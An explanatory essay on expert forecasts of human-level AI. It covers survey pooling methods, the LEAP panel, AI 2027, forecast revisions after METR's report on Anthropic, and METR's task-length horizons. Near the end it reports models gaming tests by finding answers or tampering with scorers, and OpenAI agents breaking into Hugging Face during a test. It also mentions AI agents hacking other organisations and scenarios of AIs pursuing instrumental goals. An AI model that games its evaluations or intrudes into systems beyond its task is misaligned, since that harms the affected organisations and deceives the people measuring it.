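AI Impacts produces its dates by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. A pooled probability of 50% sounds like a field that considers the question a toss-up, but it can arise in another way. Suppose 100 researchers give their chance of HLMI by 2047, and 50 of them say 90% while the other 50 say 10%. The average is

(50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.5

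The average would also be 50% if all 100 researchers had said 50%. In the divided group, though, nobody puts the chance for 2047 at 50%, and half of them are making a mistake that more evidence might correct. The median doesn't help, because if one researcher changed sides, it would jump to 90% or 10%, while the average would move by less than one percentage point.

Something close to this happened in 2023 with the question about every job. When Adamczewski plotted the individual curves for 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster of researchers near zero and another near certainty. Opinion about HLMI was less polarised but still very broad. These are the answers of the people who received a number of years and supplied the probability of HLMI:

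| Years ahead | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| 20 | 4% | 30% | 75% | 35% |
| 40 | 10% | 50% | 95% | 55% |

In the bottom row, about one respondent in seven gave HLMI at most a 10% chance of arriving within forty years, and another one in seven gave it at least 95%. Researchers do not seem to know how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

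The average in the top row is nearly twice the median because a minority gave high probabilities even for the next ten years. Their answers also affect the most alarming date in the 2023 results, the pooled 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. If one respondent in ten were certain of HLMI by then and the other nine thought it impossible, the pooled chance would still be 10%.

The other half of the respondents received probabilities and supplied the years. After curve-fitting, their 50% year for HLMI was 17 years away, compared with 34 for the people who had received the years. The published 2047 is therefore a compromise between answers of roughly 2040 and 2057 to the same question, from two randomly chosen halves of the same group. Grace and colleagues do not know which way of asking is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

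They note that the average of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate even if most of the guesses are bad. This happens when people err in different directions and their errors cancel, but averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If being given a list of years leads people to answer with dates that are too late, asking another thousand researchers the same way will not correct the average.

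### How much the calculation matters

Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 results with different methods, starting with the curves fitted to each respondent's answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of a respondent's three points but usually not the third. One person thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point, but the pooled result hardly changed, presumably because the errors are in different places for different people.

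How the answers were combined made more difference. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The average answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, but the average barely reflects how small a low probability is. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, even though that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely.

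Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. But if even one respondent gives exactly zero, the whole result is zero. Adamczewski found that in nearly every year some of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from zero or one, so he could not use this method and chose the median instead.

He also combined the questions about tasks and jobs, because both are supposed to measure when machines can do everything that people do. His results differ greatly from the date that newspapers usually quote:

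| Question and method | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every job, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His 50% year for every job is six years earlier than the published 2116.)

The year 2843 results from averaging the responses. If a fifth of respondents give a probability near zero for centuries, the average cannot reach 80% until some of their probabilities rise, even if all the other respondents are certain. The median doesn't depend on how low the minority's probabilities are, so it reaches 80% much sooner. It also suggests more confidence than the average does, because it rises from low to high probabilities in fewer years.

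Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and moderate confidence in combining the two questions, and he does not claim that 2073 is right and 2047 wrong. His recalculation shows that someone can defend a date 26 years later from the same answers, mainly by making different choices about which questions to include and how to pool the answers. He recommends giving two points instead of one, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

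### Every task and every job

The choice between the two questions matters because their answers differ by decades, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. In 2023, respondents put the full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI. According to Portfolio, the gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round.

Grace and colleagues offer several explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those who feared a war or a ban on AI research might therefore have given a later date for the automation of jobs. But a disruption would have to be very likely, and last for decades, to account for most of the gap.

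Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility and estimated when firms would actually replace their workers. Others may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey has some evidence against this second explanation. When asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, respondents most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 times), followed by science (77). If they had seen manual work as the main obstacle, more of them would presumably have named manual jobs.

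The way the survey asked about full automation of labour may partly explain why respondents gave it later dates than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then think of a job that would be automated later than most. People who answered the HLMI question did not do this. It is easier to give an early date for "every task" without picturing any of the tasks than after thinking about the most difficult one. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some respondents about particular jobs before the HLMI question.

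A similar inconsistency appears in the forecasts for individual tasks. In 2023 the pooled 50% date for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 2050. That is three years after the pooled date for HLMI, machines that can do every task, including this one. Different people answered the two questions, and three years is a small difference in data this noisy. Still, the gap suggests that respondents did not arrive at the HLMI date by estimating when machines would do the last of the hardest tasks.

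The gap makes it difficult to take either date literally. If respondents mean what they say about tasks, their dates for jobs are decades too late, but their dates for tasks could instead be too early. Adamczewski found that reports quote the earlier date far more often, but being better known is not a good reason to prefer it.

A third method gives some support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But each estimate covers only one area, and machines could not do everything until the slowest area reached human level. The method also assumes that researchers can judge how far away the goal is, which the founders of the field could not.

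Changes in the dates are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, provided that each wording biases respondents by about the same amount in every survey. The date for jobs was 28 years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one, while the date for tasks hardly changed. Since 2022, both dates have moved earlier twice. These shared shifts are better evidence of researchers' growing confidence than either date is of when human-level AI will arrive.

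### Who answers

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. That 10% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. It also mentions another survey of AI researchers that had a 4% response rate.

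A normal response rate can still conceal a large bias. Suppose that the people who replied give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, and that the silent nine-tenths would have said 30%. The figure for the whole field would then be

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32

Nobody knows what the researchers who didn't respond think, but in 2023 AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of many of them. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of it. The second group's lower response rate could skew the average forecast, because its members expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than everybody else, but the effect is probably small. If they made up 40% of respondents, for example, equal response rates would have raised their share to about 48% and moved the average date by less than a year.

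The shortage of respondents from frontier laboratories is harder to assess. If laboratory staff are a small part of the field, the shortage barely affects an estimate of what the field thinks. For example, if the pooled chance of HLMI by 2035 were 38% and laboratory staff would say 80%, adding enough of them to make up 5% of the sample would raise the pooled figure to only about 40%. The shortage matters more for predicting when HLMI will arrive, because laboratory staff may have seen systems that other researchers have not. A survey that counts everyone equally gives no extra weight to that knowledge.

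People with strong opinions about advanced AI may also be more likely to respond. The subtitle of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective". AI Impacts did not mention risk in its invitations, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Only 7.6% said that they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. This suggests that enthusiasts did not fill the sample, but it also means that over 90% of the forecasts came from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

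Respondents have become somewhat more worried about the outcomes of AI. Portfolio reports that the median chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The average rose much less, from the 16.2% given in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* to 18.3%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a modest share of respondents change their answers. In 2024, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, while 34% would have felt most optimistic with faster progress and 34% with slower progress. More of them were concerned about false information, such as deepfakes, than about powerful machines with the wrong goals. In a different survey of over 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, though someone can think a disaster has a 10%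 chance and still worry more about existing problems.

AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December of that year and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. The forecast date for HLMI had moved 13 years earlier between the second and third rounds and five years earlier between the third and fourth, with about fourteen months between rounds each time. The 2042 date therefore reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024, and they may well have changed their minds since. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is better suited to following such changes because it answers new questions every few months.

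### Whether current methods are enough

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a survey that asked how researchers expected the field to reach AGI, which a forecast date doesn't show. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI.

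The question was about methods, so this figure doesn't show that most experts think AGI is far away, although people often quote it as evidence of that. The 76% could include researchers who expect a new method in three years and AGI soon after, as well as researchers who expect neither this century. "Current approaches" is also vague. It might mean only larger language models trained on more text, or it might include training models by trial and reward and giving them tools. A respondent could reasonably doubt that the first would lead to AGI but believe that the second would.

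The AAAI result is consistent with an HLMI date of 2042. In 2006, eighteen years before the 2024 survey, few researchers expected much from neural networks, and the ImageNet victory was still six years away. Anyone who expects another change as large as deep learning by 2042 can doubt today's methods and still expect human-level machines by then. The AAAI result also fits the 2022 survey of language researchers, in which only 17% thought that scaling would be enough. The questions and respondents differed, so the two figures cannot measure a trend, but doubts about scale alone were clearly still common after ChatGPT.

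Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52.4% of the 103 researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. On timing, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% said AGI exists or is at most five years away.

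Of the 103 people, 68 gave one of the three earliest answers and 54 said a breakthrough was necessary. These add up to 122, so at least 19 people gave both answers. Unless some of them think that AGI already exists and also still needs a breakthrough, they expect the breakthrough within five years, even though they doubt current methods.

The poll is too weak to support much more than that. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way:

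1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 103) ≈ 0.097

Cybernews, a news site, counted anyone who had published or contributed to work on AI, including papers that had not been peer-reviewed. This standard is looser than that of AI Impacts, which required publication at one of six venues. Some of the answers are also hard to believe. About 6% of respondents, or six people, said that superintelligence already exists, though the poll defined it as AI that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of fields. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough, compared with just over half for AGI. A difference of about this size is what one would expect if most respondents took the definitions seriously, but the six who apparently did not are a noticeable share of such a small sample.

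## 2025 and 2026: how forecasts moved and where experts now stand

AI Impacts collected its most recent answers in December 2024. Over the next two years, several well-known forecasters pushed back their dates for advanced AI, then in 2026 moved them much earlier.

### Early 2025

At the start of 2025, the heads of the leading laboratories predicted very early dates for human-level AI. In January Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was a little more cautious. In August he expected something people could reasonably call AGI in perhaps five to ten years, possibly nearer five.

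None of these remarks included a probability. A researcher at Redwood Research tried to make Anthropic's prediction testable and concluded that it was unlikely to come true. He also wished the company had predicted intermediate milestones that outsiders could have checked before 2027.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many intermediate milestones. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI until 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents in the scenario improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, which sets off an intelligence explosion. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

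A story this detailed is very unlikely to come true in full, even if every detail is its authors' best guess. For example, the AIs in the scenario come to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal. Eli Lifland, a superforecaster and one of the authors, recalled in Filan's podcast episode *50* (2026) that he gave this a chance of maybe 10% or 20%, because an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict. The authors put their numerical forecasts in separate appendices.

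The scenario's dates were also earlier than the authors' median forecasts. In the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one author wrote that the scenario was close to most of their *modes*, the years they considered most likely, which were mostly around 2027 or 2028. Another participant objected that repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next leads a writer to a date that is too early.

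A small example shows why. Suppose that human-level AI requires three steps, one after another. Each step has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 25% chance of taking two and a 25% chance of taking five. A writer who picks the most likely duration every time will finish the story in three years. But all three steps go that quickly only one time in eight:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

The median total is seven years. A step can take four years longer than its most likely duration but not four years less, so delays and early finishes don't cancel out.

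### Late 2025

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, said that AGI was still about a decade away. The next month Ilya Sutskever, one of the students behind the ImageNet victory, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He expected that in 5 to 20 years a system would be able to learn as well as a person.

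Kokotajlo's group moved its dates later too. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), released in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less in the period before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, new evidence about this speedup led the group to change its mind again.

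Newspapers reported the December model as a retreat. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article, gave the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. It quoted Malcolm Murray, a specialist in AI risk management, who said that many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. Gary Marcus had called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) took the new dates as a reprieve. The group has since updated its forecasts three times.

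Other forecasters in those months also gave dates in the early 2030s. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a version of the AI Futures model simplified to eight parameters. It predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

### Spring and summer 2026

By then many programmers had already changed their minds. Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C* recounts that in December 2025 Karpathy tried the new coding agents, programs that write and run code on their own, and wrote that his profession was "being dramatically refactored". The report summarises a podcast by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who concluded early in 2026 that AI was in a slump and publicly reversed himself about two months later. Wiblin traced the change to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. He also pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which was growing fast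 enough to multiply by 85 in a year. That rate could not last, because it would make the company's revenue equal to the whole world's output by early 2028.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers other evidence for earlier dates, including METR's measurements and a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI. The programme also covers evidence against them, such as the trouble AI still has running a business.

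Forecasts moved earlier in steps. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an *Automated Coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised an earlier estimate of the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, though it called such guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

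Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three men work together, use the same model and see the same evidence. Their 10% dates differ by five months and their 90% dates by forty years. They agree that full automation of coding could come very soon, and disagree mostly about how long it might take if it doesn't.

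In the same update they explained a simple way of calculating the date. *Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 2 means that they work twice as fast. The method assumes that the gain above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. If U is the uplift today, A the uplift at full automation and d the doubling time, the wait is

d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at full automation and a doubling time of five months, which gives a wait of 21 months, or a date of May 2028. As with the older formula based on the computing power of the brain, a large error in the starting point changes the date fairly little. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 makes the wait 33 months,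 only a year longer. The weak point is again the assumption of steady doubling. The main evidence for it comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own productivity.

### The METR report and the forecasts of November 2026

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR based this on Anthropic's own index, which combines many tests into one score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says scores rose roughly 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year after.

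METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Progress 1.9 times as fast is a gain of 0.9 over the old rate, so the part due to AI is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this figure, rounded to 1.7, to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive of the three, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They calculated that the speed-up put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August they had judged that events were moving more slowly than in the scenario.

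Everyone who wrote the update now thinks a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a remark the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

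They reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. They also ran their full model many times, and the runs that matched METR's estimate for November had a median of February 2027. Keeping only the runs that also matched a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later again, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in those runs. Agreement among several methods is more reassuring than a single result, but most of these methods depend on about a year of data from one company.

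METR's estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI still accounted for 80% of the gain, its contribution would range from 1.08, which is hardly noticeable, to 2.52. The 80% is also a guess, and Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Most of the tests in the index also have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, so faster progress on them may not mean equally fast progress on work that is harder to grade.

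A result that was very unlikely under a model is a reason to doubt the model, but also some reason to doubt the measurement. The November authors mostly doubted their model. They could have been more cautious about the figure, which METR itself said might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, though even 1.3 would mean that progress had sped up.

Other people changed their forecasts in the same weeks. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had warned in September of losing control of AI, had recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models learn too poorly on the job to replace most workers, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he defended his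 new view that superintelligence will arrive by 2030.

Mowshowitz thought many of these people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought they should have updated months before, and pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. If he is right, part of the jump in November came from forecasters believing the laboratories' claims only after an independent group had confirmed them.

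The November dates apply only if the laboratories do not deliberately slow down. In September, Amodei had publicly called on them to slow down, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked into other organisations' systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed. Around the beginning of December, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which set out what he wanted from legislation, according to Zvi. If the companies do slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, that will be only weak evidence that the forecasters were wrong.

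### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most of the people who changed their dates in November write about AI timelines regularly and know each other's work. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys a much broader group. It began in June 2025 and will run for three years. In its first months it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, plus 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panelists answer a new set of questions about once a month and explain their reasoning in writing.

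In the spring of 2026 the institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It also could not cost more than five times as much as a person.

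The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. As with the superforecasters' median of 2047, multiplying by 0.8 gives the overall chances:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

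The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, so a newspaper that says experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050 has the date too early.

This definition produces later dates than most other definitions of AGI would. A system that outperformed nearly every lawyer, engineer and accountant but failed at one unusual office job would not qualify. Panelists also had to predict when most of their colleagues would agree that the standard had been met, which could take years of argument. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary uses an even stricter standard, requiring AI to outperform the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. It is unclear how many panelists had that standard in mind.

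In the panel's early results, experts disagreed mostly within their professional groups. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with each other on many questions, and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. On whether AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, for example, the most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance and the least optimistic quarter 30% or less. These results do not fit well with the idea that the gap between the panel and the heads of the laboratories exists because insiders know more, or because they are selling something.

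The panel has changed its views slowly. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer. These increases are small for a period in which Kokotajlo pushed back his date for automated coding and then moved it earlier.

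One likely reason is that the two groups focus on different things. One measurement at one company can move a forecast for automated coding by a year. Someone who expects automating the last few office jobs to take until 2050 has much less reason to change that date when AI gets better at writing code. The panel also gave its AGI dates in April and May, six months before the METR report, so those dates cannot reflect its members' reactions to the report.

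The first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute originally reported as the chance that the average expert gave it. But a panelist who is certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, even though she thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose it. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out, but the older version still appears in some summaries.

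### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Ege Erdil, a researcher who now works at Google DeepMind, has long disagreed with Kokotajlo about dates. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI, they estimated when machines could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was four years and Erdil's was forty. In 2025, when Erdil was helping to start a company to automate all work, he told Patel that AGI would take about three more decades.

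Their views had moved much closer by November 2026, when they spoke in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). By Patel's account, Erdil's median for full automation was now 2040, fourteen years away. The three questions differed slightly, but full automation is at least as demanding as automating remote jobs, so most of the change must be real. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

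They disagreed mainly about a *software-only* intelligence explosion, one that happens while the number of chips stays about the same. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years and thought the evidence did not justify more. Patel summarized the disagreement as being about whether AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave that around a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

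A disagreement of this size can produce very different medians. Let p be the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and s the chance of reaching full automation by 2040 without one. If an explosion would certainly bring full automation by 2040, the overall chance by that year is

p + (1 − p) × s

Erdil's p is 0.2. For his median to be 2040, the total has to be 0.5, so s has to be 0.375. Someone who agrees with him about s but sets p at 0.55 would put the chance of full automation by 2040 at 0.72, and their median could come soon after the explosion, perhaps around 2030. The two medians are about ten years apart, although they disagree only about how likely one event is in the next few years.

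The next two years will provide some evidence about who is right, but probably won't settle the question. Erdil gives a probability of 0.8 that 2029 will begin without an intelligence explosion, while Kokotajlo gives 0.45. If no explosion has happened by then, the evidence will favour Erdil by a factor of about 1.8, and if one has, it will favour Kokotajlo by a factor of 2.75. Their predictions for 2027 may be more informative. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

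Both men thought even 20% was high enough that governments needed a plan. Patel had expected a debate, but found that they agreed on far more than he had thought.

### Positions by date of statement

| Person or group | Event | Date or probability | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | January 2025 |
| Altman | AGI | Probably before January 2029 | January 2025 |
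| Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Perhaps 2030 to 2035 | August 2025 |
| Karpathy | AGI | About 2035 | October 2025 |
| Sutskever | AI that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 | November 2025 |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
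| Kokotajlo | AI fully automates AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | November 2026 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 |

The first five statements are at least a year old, and some of these people may have changed their minds. Karpathy gave his estimate two months before the new coding agents impressed him. Altman has also set a target, which is different from a forecast. In October 2025 he said that OpenAI's internal goal was to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it might "totally fail." The company still has that goal and says it is making strong progress.

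The exact wording of Patel's forecast comes from The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. The forecast places him among the confident forecasters, though he still agrees with the sceptics that today's models learn poorly on the job. He expects researchers, more and more of them AI systems, to fix the problem. LeCun argued in 2023 that language models lead away from human-level AI, a view that can't be recorded as a year in a table.

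## Why confident forecasters expect human-level AI soon

Most of the confident forecasters accept that today's models lack some human abilities. They still expect human-level AI soon because models have been improving quickly and AI has begun to speed up the research that improves it. Their best-known evidence is a measurement of the length of tasks that AI systems can finish.

### From hours of work to months

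Ordinary tests are little help with long-range forecasts. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the usual problem: models learn to score nearly full marks on a test, researchers write a harder one, and nobody can compare the two sets of scores. METR put different tests on one scale by measuring how long skilled people take to do the tasks. It combined three sets of tasks, mostly software work. The easiest take a developer between one and thirty seconds, and the hardest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

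Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^b]

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, P(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% *time horizon*. The horizon refers to the time a person needs, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

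The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on one of these curves, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These imply that b is about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by a third. On the same curve, the model would be 90% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes.

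To get a date, forecasters assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

METR originally found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months. At that rate, AI would have an even chance of completing month-long software projects in 27 months, by May 2028. Progress has been faster since 2024, and a common estimate of the doubling time is four months, which would bring the date forward to May 2027, 15 months away.

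One objection is that few employers would rely on a worker who fails half the time. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 was about 11 times shorter than its 50% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If that ratio held, 80% reliability on month-long projects would come 14 months after 50% reliability at the faster rate and two years after it at the slower one. Confident forecasters can reply that the delay is only a year or two, and that the 80% horizon is growing too. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026.

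A more serious problem is that METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. It thought the upper limit of its estimate for Opus 4.5, more than 20 hours, was probably noise from limited data. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that came after Opus 4.6, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers any measurement above that unreliable. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours by extrapolating from other evidence. The difference between 16 and 87 hours equals ten months of progress at the faster rate, so the chart can no longer show whether the trend is continuing.

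Models can also pass a test without doing the task, for example by finding the answers or tampering with the program that marks it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. If a model succeeds on half the tasks at its measured horizon but cheats on a fifth of those successes, its true success rate there is 40%. With a curve like Opus 4.5's, its true horizon is half as long. If every model cheated this much, the forecast would be delayed by only one doubling. If newer models cheat more than older ones, however, the measured trend is too steep.

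Finally, test tasks are tidier than real work. One of METR's *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Second Thoughts argued that METR's original study provided little evidence about when AI could replace most remote workers and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts.

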